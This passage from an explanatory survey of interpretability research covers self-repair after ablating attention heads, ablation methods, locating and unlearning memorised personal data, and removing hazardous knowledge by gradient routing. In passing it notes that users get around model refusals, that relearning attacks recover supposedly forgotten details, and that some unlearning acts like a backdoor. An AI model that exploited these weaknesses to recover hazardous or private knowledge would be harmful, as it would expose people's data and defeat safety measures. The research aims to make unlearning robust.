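| S-inhibition heads (4) | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
| Name movers (3) | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers (2) | Lower the score of the name that the name movers raise |
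| Backup name movers (8) | Copy the name when the name movers are off |

The name movers come close to having a function of their own. Wang and colleagues tested them on many other names, and more than 95% of the time the name a head read was among the five it promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Knowing the circuit also led the researchers to a failure. If the circuit discards whichever name is repeated, a passage that repeats both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The circuit therefore helped to show when the model fails. Wang and colleagues did not try to fix the failure, and they concede that anyone could have found such passages by trying enough of them.

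To check that they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues switched off all three at once. The score difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads now wrote the name to the output. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers, but the other four had been doing other things, such as copying both names equally. The researchers suspected that this backup behavior came from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

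### What single ablations miss

Suppose component A supplies 3 units of evidence for an answer. Component B supplies none while A is active and 2 units when A is inactive.

| Switched off | Evidence left | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 3 |

Someone who ablates one component at a time will credit A with a third of what it supplies and dismiss B altogether. The separate ablations reduce the evidence for the answer by a total of 1 unit, but ablating both components together reduces it by 3. The other 2 units are an interaction, which only shows up when both are off. If the answer is wrong and an engineer wants to get rid of it, switching off A alone may well fail, because two thirds of the evidence remains. Switching off B alone seems pointless, but a repair by deletion has to include it.

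In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The score difference on their sentences was 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

They also proved that measuring each component separately in the intact model can't always reveal a backup. A component that does nothing until another one fails can have the same activity and ablation effect as one that never does anything. Their method therefore removes the known components first, then ablates each remaining head and ranks the heads by how much their effect has grown. In the example, B's effect grows from 0 to 2. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup above another head about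 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

### How much the rest of the model restores

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested whether compensation occurs beyond this one task. They ablated each layer in turn of a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, and compared the layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's score, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far the score falls when later layers recompute after the ablation.

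The total effect of ablating a layer should be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because the ablation can also disrupt later layers. In most layers it was smaller. In the middle of the model, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this came from another attention layer that increased its contribution, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer but lowered it less after the ablation. The developers had trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation for compensation.

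Ablating a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families, focusing on the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but its size varied greatly from token to token, and the model sometimes did better without the head.

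Part of the compensation came from rescaling. A model rescales its final vector to a standard size before computing its final scores. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left. By a rough estimate, this made up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Neurons that partly cancel a head's output also contributed. If a head adds 1 unit to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. Different neurons did this on different prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

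### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components oppose the main signal all the time, and that an ablation merely releases them. The table for A and B fits this account, since B could always supply 2 units minus two thirds of A's output, but B could also be a switch that comes on when A fails. Turning A down to 1.5 would distinguish these possibilities. B would supply 1 unit if it always opposed A, but might still supply nothing if it were a switch.

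Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the signal for the verdict. They weakened that signal in steps and measured the contribution of 81 later units, each a neuron or a direction in the model's weights. Of these, 68 responded roughly in a straight line:

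contribution = *own* + *γλ*

Here *λ* is the strength of the main signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. The slope *γ* was negative for 52 units, making them counterweights, and positive for the other 16. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of a unit's range. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

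This is good evidence that much of what looks like an emergency response is ordinary behaviour, but weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way. The true-or-false test covered one task at one token, the researchers had picked the 81 units because their weights were linked to words about truth and falsity, and some units did not follow the law.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes it more plausible that components oppose each other during normal operation, because it reports such opposition without any ablation. In five of the seven model families examined, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the model tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When the strength of one layer's contribution was changed, the next layer adjusted its correction. The paper suggests this helps explain why engineers must amplify a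 feature so heavily to steer a model with it. GPT-2, on which much of this research relies, doesn't show the pattern and so may be unusual.

If counterweights are the main mechanism, self-repair is weaker evidence against separable parts than it first seems. In the example, switching off A changes B's input but not its rule (2 minus two thirds of A). That satisfies the modularity requirement that Woodward and others place on mechanisms, which concerns the relationships between variables, not their values. A and B can be distinct parts with distinct jobs even though nobody can learn those jobs by deleting one part at a time.

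### Larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that bigger models have less spare capacity on the name task. They compared six models from the Pythia family, which differ in size but share the same training data in the same order. In each, they ablated heads that retrieve the name until they had removed 0.5 from the score difference. The model with 410 million weights restored 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the model with 12 billion weights restored only about a quarter of the loss.

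Much of the difference came from copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of the name the model is about to give. In the smallest model these heads subtract 25% of the final score difference, so an ablation can release a lot of suppression. In the largest they subtract about 5%. The largest model does have backups. When Gupta and colleagues held 34 responding heads at their normal output, the damage rose by a further 0.30, in an experiment that removed about 0.85. But the responses of all the remaining heads added up to little, perhaps because some of them cancelled each other.

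Model size alone can't explain how much a model compensates. The 7-billion-weight model that McGrath and colleagues studied restored about 70% of the loss on factual prompts, while the Pythia model of nearly the same size restored only about a third on the name task. The two experiments differed in the task, the model family and the size of the ablated component. Some behaviours may have no strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search in four models for a second circuit after the removal of the one that handles animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. The search found no compact replacement, though its method could have missed a diffuse one. Compensation is common, but engineers can't assume a fixed amount of it, and a result from a small model may not carry over to a large one.

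### Zero, mean, resampled and optimal ablation

An ablation has to put something in place of the component's output, and the choice can change the verdict.

| Kind | Replacement | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | The component may never output 0 in normal use |
| Mean | The average over a set of inputs | The result depends on which inputs are in the set |
| Resampled | The component's output on another input, drawn at random | It inserts information about the other input |
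| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | A component looks unimportant if the model can manage with a well-chosen constant |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain the problem by separating two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information that the rest of the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they search for the constant

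*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of *L*(*M*(*x*, *a*), *M*(*x*))

where *M*(*x*) is the model's normal output on input *x*, *M*(*x*, *a*) is its output with the component fixed at *a*, and *L* measures the difference between them. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage. A randomly drawn replacement does the average damage of the constants it is drawn from, and an average can't be lower than the minimum.

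On the name task, the typical component's loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of its loss under resampling and 33.0% of its loss under mean ablation. On this account, most of the damage that the usual methods measure comes from spoofing. However, optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem of self-repair. It measures how well the model could do without component A, so if component B compensates, A still looks unimportant.

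On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, ablation methods can have very different effects on a single neuron. Suppose its activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 4, favours neither answer. Zero ablation on the true statement sets the activity to 0, which is twice as far below the midpoint as the value for the false statement. This reverses the signal and doubles it instead of removing it (*λ* = −2). Mean ablation removes the signal if the average happens to be 4. Resampling might insert a 6, which changes nothing, or a 2, which reverses the signal without changing its size. A researcher who chose zero ablation would report a larger effect for the neuron and a larger response from the components that compensate for it.

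Wang and colleagues used mean ablation because zero ablation gave noisy results. They averaged over sentences with three different names, because ordinary sentences from the task all repeat a name and their average would have preserved the information that a name was repeated.

### Finding parts that are not there

Self-repair leads researchers to overlook components, but they can also credit a component with a special function that it doesn't have. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip whose workings engineers understand completely. In one experiment, they removed transistors one at a time from a simulation of the chip while it ran video games. Some removals stopped one game and left the others running. Each of these transistors only takes part in simple operations, such as addition, that any program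 might use. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these accurate measurements that the transistors are specialised for that game. Ablations of a language model on three tasks carry the same risk, because a head that matters for only one of them may matter for many others that nobody tested.

A second warning comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025), which argues that several methods for studying AI models return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a similar problem in brain imaging. In a 2009 demonstration, a dead salmon in a scanner appeared to respond to photographs of people because the analysis tested so many places in its brain that some were bound to show a response by chance.

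In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activity of BERT, an older language model. The probes did better than guessing at every layer. But when the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random ones. A random network still passes on information about the words in a review, and a probe can use it. For probes that identify parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model beat the random copies. A successful probe therefore shows that information is available in a layer, but not that training built a mechanism there.

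The remedy for this particular error is a statistical test. Researchers run the same analysis on *B* randomised networks, count how many score at least as well as the real one, and calculate

*p* = (1 + that count) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But the test doesn't detect when an explanation leaves out a backup. If two routes through a model are each enough to produce an answer, an explanation that names only one of them would still pass, because that route is real. Méloux and colleagues say such cases call for more varied interventions.

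### Ablating sets of components

Wang and colleagues had proposed one such check, which requires a circuit to match the full model both before and after the same heads are removed from each. Suppose a model has two parallel routes to the answer, and a circuit contains only one of them. The circuit will match the intact model, but when that route is removed from both, the circuit will fail while the model still reaches the answer by the other route.

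The paper's circuit achieved 87% of the model's score difference. It passed the second check when the researchers removed random heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found mismatches of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full score difference of 3.56. So even this unusually thorough account of a behaviour is incomplete. Nobody can check every set, since 144 heads already form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

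The method of Gong and colleagues avoids most of this work if someone has already found the main components. As a control, they repeated the search for backups with 16 other groups of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage. With these groups, the search did worse than chance on average. The method's success therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does.

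Repairing a model by deleting components would require deleting their backups too, which raises the risk of damaging other abilities. Gong and colleagues give a first indication of how large that damage might be. When they removed the name movers and the eight heads that their method ranked highest, the model's predictions on unrelated text changed by 0.14 on a standard measure (KL divergence), compared with 0.24 when the eight extra heads were chosen at random. The smaller change is encouraging, but it does not show which other abilities suffered.

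Restoring a lost ability can also require many components. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes 54 cases in which researchers damaged a model by removing heads and then put heads back. With the heads removed, the models typically answered 4 of 15 test items correctly. Restoring the best single head they tried raised this to 5.5, and restoring all of them raised it to 8. Repairing one component was rarely enough, even though the researchers had caused the damage and knew exactly where it was.

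## Removing memorised personal data

Language models memorise some of their training text word for word, which can include private details. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, found 105 passages that GPT-2 XL could reproduce almost exactly. Seven contained contact information, such as a journalist's email address. Developers could delete such details from the training text and train the model again, but this costs far too much to repeat for every complaint. They would rather remove the details from the trained model and keep everything else it learned.

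Unlearning can either suppress a memorised phone number or erase it, and the two look the same to someone asking the model questions. If the number is suppressed, the model stops giving it, but the weights still contain enough information to reproduce it. Erasure removes that information, so that neither a cleverly worded prompt nor further training on other data can bring the number back. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, found that existing methods mostly suppress knowledge and barely change the vectors of weights that encode a concept. Ablating those vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less susceptible to attack.

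Engineers can change a model's answer to a factual question by editing any of many parts of the model. Erasing memorised data ought to depend more on location, because a method that leaves the data in the weights has not erased it. To test whether it does, researchers need to know which weights hold the data.

### Why the true location is usually unknown

Nobody knows which weights in an ordinary model store a particular phone number, because training adjusts billions of weights together and leaves no record of which adjustments stored it. Researchers can apply an attribution method, which scores components by how much they seem to contribute to an output, but then they have to find out whether the method is right. *LACUNA* points out that checking it against a second attribution method is circular. For example, two methods that both pick the neurons most active while the model recites the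 number will agree closely, even if those neurons only pass the number on and other neurons store it.

Chang and colleagues got around this by planting the information themselves. They took 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training text was collected. For each sentence, they made a fresh copy of a model, picked a small random set of neurons, and trained only those neurons' output weights until the copy had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether attribution methods could find those neurons. In a model with 6.9 billion weights, where they had trained 0.1% of the neurons, the 0.1% that the best method ranked highest included nearly half of the trained ones.

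Passages that the model had memorised in ordinary training were harder to isolate. The researchers switched off the 0.5% of neurons that one method linked to a passage. Accuracy fell by 58 percentage points on that passage, but also by 15 points on other memorised passages. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one mailing address also damaged other addresses. The method may have identified the wrong neurons, or the model may store related passages in shared neurons. The researchers can't determine which explanation is right without knowing where the passages are stored.

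### Planting personal data in chosen weights

Matteo Boglioni and colleagues published *LACUNA* in July 2026 to test unlearning methods on planted data. They took 1,200 invented people from an existing collection and focused on four details about each: email address, phone number, birth city and driving licence number. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own 5% of the eligible weights, chosen individually at random. All weights were eligible except those in the input vectors, the rescaling steps and the last two layers.

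They then continued training two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about the invented people. Text about a person could change only the weights in that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. The models' scores on general tests changed little. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, neither model memorised enough to be useful, so 5% was the smallest share that worked.

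The researchers kept only the people whose details a model had memorised. For each kind of detail, they put 100 people from three groups in a forget set and 100 people from the other three groups in a retain set. A perfectly targeted method would therefore change a known 15% of the eligible weights and leave unchanged the 15% that hold the retain set's details.

The task is easier than a real request because the forget and retain sets always cover different kinds of detail. For example, a model might have to forget email addresses and keep licence numbers. Some methods performed poorly when both sets covered the same kind. But removing a person's email address requires a method that can handle this case, since the model should still know the public email addresses of companies and government offices.

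### Two objectives for forgetting

Ordinary training lowers a loss, *L*, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Gradient Difference reverses this for the forget set by minimising

*αL*<sub>retain</sub> − *γL*<sub>forget</sub>

where *α* and *γ* set the balance between keeping and forgetting. It has no built-in stopping point. As the probability of an unwanted answer approaches zero, its loss keeps growing, so the training can go on pushing long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

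SimNPO has a brake. For a question *x* whose answer *y* is |*y*| tokens long, let *π*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. SimNPO minimises the average over the forget set of

−(2/*β*) log *σ*(−(*β*/|*y*|) log *π*(*y*|*x*) − *δ*)

usually together with an ordinary loss on the retain set. The function *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *β* and *δ* are settings. If *δ* is 0, the strength with which each answer pushes on the weights is proportional to

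2*p*<sup>*β*</sup> / (1 + *p*<sup>*β*</sup>)

where *p* is the average probability per token (the geometric mean). With *β* = 10, this is 1 when the model is certain of the answer, 0.52 when *p* is 0.9 and only 0.002 when *p* is 0.5. The training therefore concentrates on answers that the model still remembers. SimNPO is a simplified form of negative preference optimisation (NPO), which measures the answer's probability relative to what the original model gave it.

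Boglioni and colleagues compared four methods. SimNPO could change any weight. AlphaEdit, which edits along directions that other facts hardly use, changed feed-forward weights in five early layers. MemFlex selected the parts of the model where forgetting and retaining called for different changes, and trained only those. OracleGrad was Gradient Difference restricted to the weights in which the researchers had planted the forget set.

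### Forgetting without finding the weights

To measure how well each method targeted the forget groups, the researchers scored each weight by how much, or in what direction, unlearning had changed it. They then calculated the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups scores higher than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. For example, if two forget weights score 5 and 2, and three others score 3, 1 and 1, the forget weight scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A method that ignores where weights are located gets about 0.5. The researchers tried several kinds of score for each method and reported the most favourable.

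These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The first two columns give the share of tokens the model still got right.

| Method | Addresses to forget | Details to keep | Change in MMLU, points | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.2 | 0.915 |

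SimNPO targeted the right weights barely better than chance, yet it made the model forget most of the intended data. It cut the average probability of the right address to 0.9%, and rephrasing the questions made almost no difference. For phone numbers, it did slightly better than OracleGrad, leaving 1.7% of tokens correct compared with 6.3%. OracleGrad's AUC is high by design, because the method could change only the right weights.

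Collateral damage differs more clearly between the methods in the larger model. SimNPO lowered that model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5. OracleGrad's advantage may come from knowing the location, but it may also come from leaving 85% of the eligible weights untouched, which might have limited the damage wherever the remaining 15% were. MemFlex gives some support for the second explanation. In the larger model, it removed email addresses as thoroughly as OracleGrad with the same MMLU loss, even though its AUC was at chance level (0.500).

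MemFlex caused harm that MMLU did not detect. After it removed the email addresses, the larger model still ranked the right tokens first for the details it was meant to keep, but the probability it gave those answers fell almost to zero. OracleGrad left that probability at 99.9%. Checking only whether the answers were still correct would not have revealed this difference between the two repairs.

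### Further training brings some details back

Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten details. They trained each unlearned model to answer questions about a separate set of people, who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set but whose details the model had also memorised. This training included none of the forgotten details. The researchers then prompted the model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had at least one detail leaked.

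For email addresses, large parts of the forget set came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex. Less came back after SimNPO, and the least after OracleGrad, the method that changed the right weights. So the models had often kept information that they no longer gave in their answers.

The advantage did not extend to phone and licence numbers, for which SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did. MemFlex, which had leaked many email addresses, leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, and Boglioni and colleagues have no explanation for this. The details that resurfaced after SimNPO mostly belonged to the same people as those that resurfaced after OracleGrad, so some details may be harder to remove. The larger model leaked less in general. That might be a real difference between the models, or the attack might have been too weak for the larger one.

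A bigger problem with attributing the email result to location is that OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its objective as well as in the weights it can change. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to run Gradient Difference on the planted weights and on an equally large random set of weights, then give both models the same further training.

### The same objective in the right and the wrong place

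Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had already made the first half of that comparison in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* They used two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors.

1. They trained a model on 90% of the questions, allowing every weight to change.
2. They picked 10% of the model's neurons at random and taught it the remaining 10% of the questions by changing only those neurons' output weights.
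3. They made it unlearn these questions by changing either the same output weights or those of an equally large random set of other neurons.

Because stronger unlearning usually does more damage, a comparison at a single strength can favour either location. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the weights from before and after unlearning in 21 proportions, measured forgetting and retention for each blend, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. With NPO in the 8-billion-weight model, the area was 0.619 for the true location and 0.625 for the random one. They tested four unlearning objectives in both models and repeated each comparison five times. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the smallest *p*-value was 0.31.

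As with wrong facts, training can outweigh the stored information instead of removing it. If a planted neuron adds 4 units of evidence for the right digit of a phone number, training can reduce this to 0 or make another neuron contribute −4. Testing the model's answers won't reveal which happened, but in the second case anything that later weakens the other neuron will bring the digit back.

Lee and colleagues suspected that their objectives were too indirect, since these only reward changes in the final answer. So they also trained the output of every feed-forward module to match that of the model from step 1, which had never seen the questions to be forgotten. The match was about as close with the random neurons as with the planted ones, which makes it less likely that the objectives were the problem. But they did no further training, so they could not tell whether unlearning at the true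 location would have lasted longer.

They also tested three existing methods for choosing where to unlearn, this time on models trained in the usual way. Choosing neurons at random balanced forgetting and retention better than any of the three methods in both models, although the margin was sometimes tiny.

### Where data is stored and where an update works best

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, argue that localised unlearning runs together two questions. One is which weights are associated with the information. The other is which weights would give the best result if the chosen method could change only those. They measure the result as

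*J* = forgetting gained − collateral damage

and the best set of weights is the one that gives the highest *J* at the end of unlearning. That set depends on the objective, the length of training and whatever else the weights do. A method could find every weight that holds a phone number and still have no information about any of these.

To test the distinction, Qian and colleagues planted 36 invented facts in a model with 7 billion weights. Each fact was stored either in the model's original weights or in a LoRA adapter, a set of small extra matrices whose output is added to that of the original weights. A localisation score distinguished the two storage places with an AUC of 0.981. The researchers then tried to remove each fact by applying NPO, an unlearning method, to each place separately, with the same training batches and about 6 million adjustable weights each time. Unlearning in the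 place where the fact was stored gave the better result for only 17 of the 36 facts.

The storage site matched the better place to edit only about half the time because changing the adapter was better for 35 of the 36 facts, wherever the fact was stored. If the researchers stored half of the facts in each place, as their use of 18 matched pairs suggests, the adapter would be the storage site for only half of them. The experiment shows that someone choosing between these two places would have done better to ignore the location and always pick the adapter. It doesn't show that location is useless for choosing among the model's original weights, where most unlearning takes place.

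Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by the predicted effect of the update itself. For each group of weights, they estimate what a small unlearning step would do and calculate

score = (*F* − max(*R*, *P*, 0)) / (|*N*| + *ε*)

Here *F* is the predicted forgetting, *R* and *P* are the predicted damage to retained data and to other protected behaviour, *N* is the predicted change on neutral text, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose group A has *F* = 5 and *R* = 4, group B has *F* = 3 and *R* = 0.5, and both have *P* = 0 and *N* = 1. If we ignore *ε*, A scores 1 and B scores 2.5. Changing A would remove more of the unwanted data, but B is the better place for a repair.

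The choice of weights also depends heavily on the objective. When the researchers used their score to pick equally large sets of weights for NPO and SimNPO, the two sets shared only about a quarter of their weights. They also compared ten other ways of choosing weights on the larger LACUNA model. One based on causal effects came first with NPO and eighth with SimNPO, while another rose from eighth to second. Random choice came ninth with NPO and tenth with SimNPO. But on a version of TOFU, random choice came third of the ten with both objectives, ahead of several methods designed to find the relevant weights.

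The paper's own method, which can also revise the set of weights during training, did better than its selected rivals on LACUNA with NPO and SimNPO. With Gradient Difference, it did worse on average than five of eight rivals, mainly because it did badly on birth cities. Predicting the effect of an update seems a better guide than location alone, but it is not yet reliable.

### What the location is worth

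Engineers don't need to know where a model stores personal data to suppress it. SimNPO removed most of the planted details from the model's answers with almost no tendency to change the weights that stored them, and Lee and colleagues found that using the true location didn't help with any of their four objectives. Similarly, in the experiments on wrong facts, edits worked in layers that causal tracing had not picked out.

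Knowing the location probably helps make removal last. Besides the LACUNA result for email addresses, some evidence comes from models that handle both images and text. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) describes a method that makes such models forget particular people by changing only certain early and middle feed-forward layers, which several tests had linked to identity. After an attacker retrained the model on 10%, 20% or 30% of the forgotten people, the model recovered fewer of the others overall with this method than with rival methods. But the method also protects other abilities differently from its rivals, so this evidence has the same weakness. In the experiments on athletes, edits to the fact-lookup stage were also harder to undo than edits guided by causal tracing. Guo and colleagues had expected this, because an attacker may find another way to extract knowledge that an edit leaves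 in the residual stream.

Knowing the location isn't enough to choose the best repair. However, Qian and colleagues judged their repairs only by the model's behaviour at the end of unlearning. The adapter may have performed best by suppressing facts that the original weights still held. If so, further training might reverse the ranking. A developer who only wants to stop a chatbot from reciting a phone number can accept that risk more easily than one who plans to publish the weights.

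A failure is easier to repair in a model with separable parts, but none of this suggests that repair requires them. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models that differed in entanglement, the degree to which the knowledge to be forgotten shares internal structure with the knowledge to be kept. With the same data and three unlearning algorithms, the less entangled models consistently forgot more for a given amount of collateral damage.

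### Data that nobody planted

Details about the invented people have a clear location in LACUNA's models because the researchers imposed one. When they let text about these people change any weight, the models memorised far more of it, which suggests that ordinary training would spread the same details over more than 5% of the weights. Chang and colleagues found signs of this spreading in naturally memorised passages. Switching off neurons across many layers erased a passage much more effectively than switching off the same number in a single layer. If a real phone number is spread out like this and shares its neurons with other numbers, it may have no distinct location for an oracle to identify.

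The planted location is also unusual. The researchers scattered each group's weights at random, so every layer contains some of them and looking for the right layer doesn't help. This puts AlphaEdit and MemFlex at a disadvantage, because they choose whole modules. Boglioni and colleagues also checked how accurately both methods targeted weights within their chosen modules, and the accuracy was no better there. The random scatter could still hide an ability to find the right layer, which would be useful if ordinary models kept personal data in particular layers. However, in early trials the models memorised about equally well whether each group had scattered weights or whole neurons and attention heads, so the data doesn't seem to need a particular kind of location.

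The researchers know which weights the planted text could change, but not how much each of them contributes to a given phone number. The other weights still help to read the question and produce the answer. Text and questions about invented people also made up an unusually large share of the training data, 3.4 billion of 7.7 billion tokens. A real person's number may appear on only a few web pages, and a detail that a model has seen so rarely might be easier or harder to erase.

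Boglioni and colleagues accept that a model trained in the ordinary way may not store memorised data in one place. For sensitive data, they suggest confining memorisation to chosen weights or modules during training, so that developers know where to look if they later have to remove the data.

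## Removing hazardous knowledge from models trained to keep it separate

A model fails when it explains how to make a virus more dangerous, or how to break into a hospital's network, to people who could use the answers to do harm, even if the answers are correct. Developers can train the model to refuse, but determined users often get around refusals, so some developers would rather remove the knowledge.

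### Knowledge that survives unlearning

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models that had undergone unlearning to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They compared what activates each neuron, and what it adds to the residual stream, with the same neuron in the original model. They defend the choice of neurons as units in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). Most of the unlearning methods appeared to suppress the knowledge instead of erasing it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. The methods whose forgetting generalised seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor, a trained response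 that certain inputs set off.

Picking the right answer from a list takes less knowledge than carrying out an attack, so the count doesn't measure how dangerous these models still are. Examining neurons helped Shone and Dunlap judge whether a repair had worked, which is a different task from making one.

Developers can avoid the problem by filtering hazardous text out of the training data, but they need to know which text is hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, and filtering with it removes over 8% of the training data. Developers can instead train on all the data but steer what the model learns from hazardous text into weights chosen in advance, much as *LACUNA* did with invented personal details. They can then delete those weights.

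### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a general way to do this. In ordinary training, the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure then works backwards from the error. For each weight, it calculates a gradient, which is how much the error would change if that weight increased slightly, and it adjusts the weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing changes the backward calculation. If *v* is a part of the network and the parts *u* take its output as input, the error signal *g* at *v* becomes

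*g<sub>v</sub>* = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *α<sub>vu</sub>* · *g<sub>u</sub>* · ∂*u*/∂*v*

The researchers set each *α* according to the text. If every *α* is 1, training is ordinary. An *α* of 0 stops the error signal from passing back through that connection. This doesn't change the prediction, so the whole network still processes a hazardous text, but training on that text updates only some of the weights.

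Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuild the pictures. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the rest. A second network, which received only the last 16 numbers, could rebuild 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same picture for every lower digit. Leaving the lower digits out of the training data would not have achieved this, because a network trained on only half of the digits learns a code that also works well for the other half.

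To remove knowledge from language models, the researchers used a three-step procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate.

1. Add new neurons to several layers before training.
2. Train the model on all the text. For chosen tokens in the text to be forgotten, reduce the learning rate of the original weights in those layers, sometimes to below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on wanted text to repair the damage.

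The researchers tested gradient routing on a small model trained on children's stories, to remove its ability to continue stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands. When only some of these stories had labels, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories. It also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed. When every forest story had a label, filtering resisted retraining best, so the results favour gradient routing over filtering only when labels are incomplete. After a correction for general damage to the model, gradient routing did no better than representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on unwanted text.

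### Why unlabelled text ends up in the right place

Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Suppose labelled articles have taught the designated neurons to predict "vaccine" after certain phrases. An unlabelled article about influenza activates the same neurons, which already predict the word fairly well. Little error remains, so training does little to build the same knowledge into the other weights.

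A rival design supports this explanation. It had one module for forest stories and another for everything else, and it used only one of them on any given story. When some forest stories were unlabelled, deleting the forest module made the model better at forest stories. The forest module had been inactive on the unlabelled ones, so the other module learned from them, along with a much larger body of text. So a model can have a cleanly separate part for a subject and still keep most of its knowledge of that subject elsewhere.

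The researchers also tried a model with 700 million weights. They routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and by 1.94 on general web text, so it initially did more damage to what they wanted to keep. Most of the damage to general text disappeared after 32 training steps on such text. The researchers then retrained the model on two biology examples, which left the loss 0.18 above its original value on biology and 0.03 above it on general text. On average, the model gave the right token about 17% less probability than the original model did in biology, and 3% less on general text. The biology figure hardly changed when they left out the 20 routed tokens, so the effect extended beyond those words. The effect is still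 modest, and the model was much smaller than those people use today.

### Selective Gradient Masking

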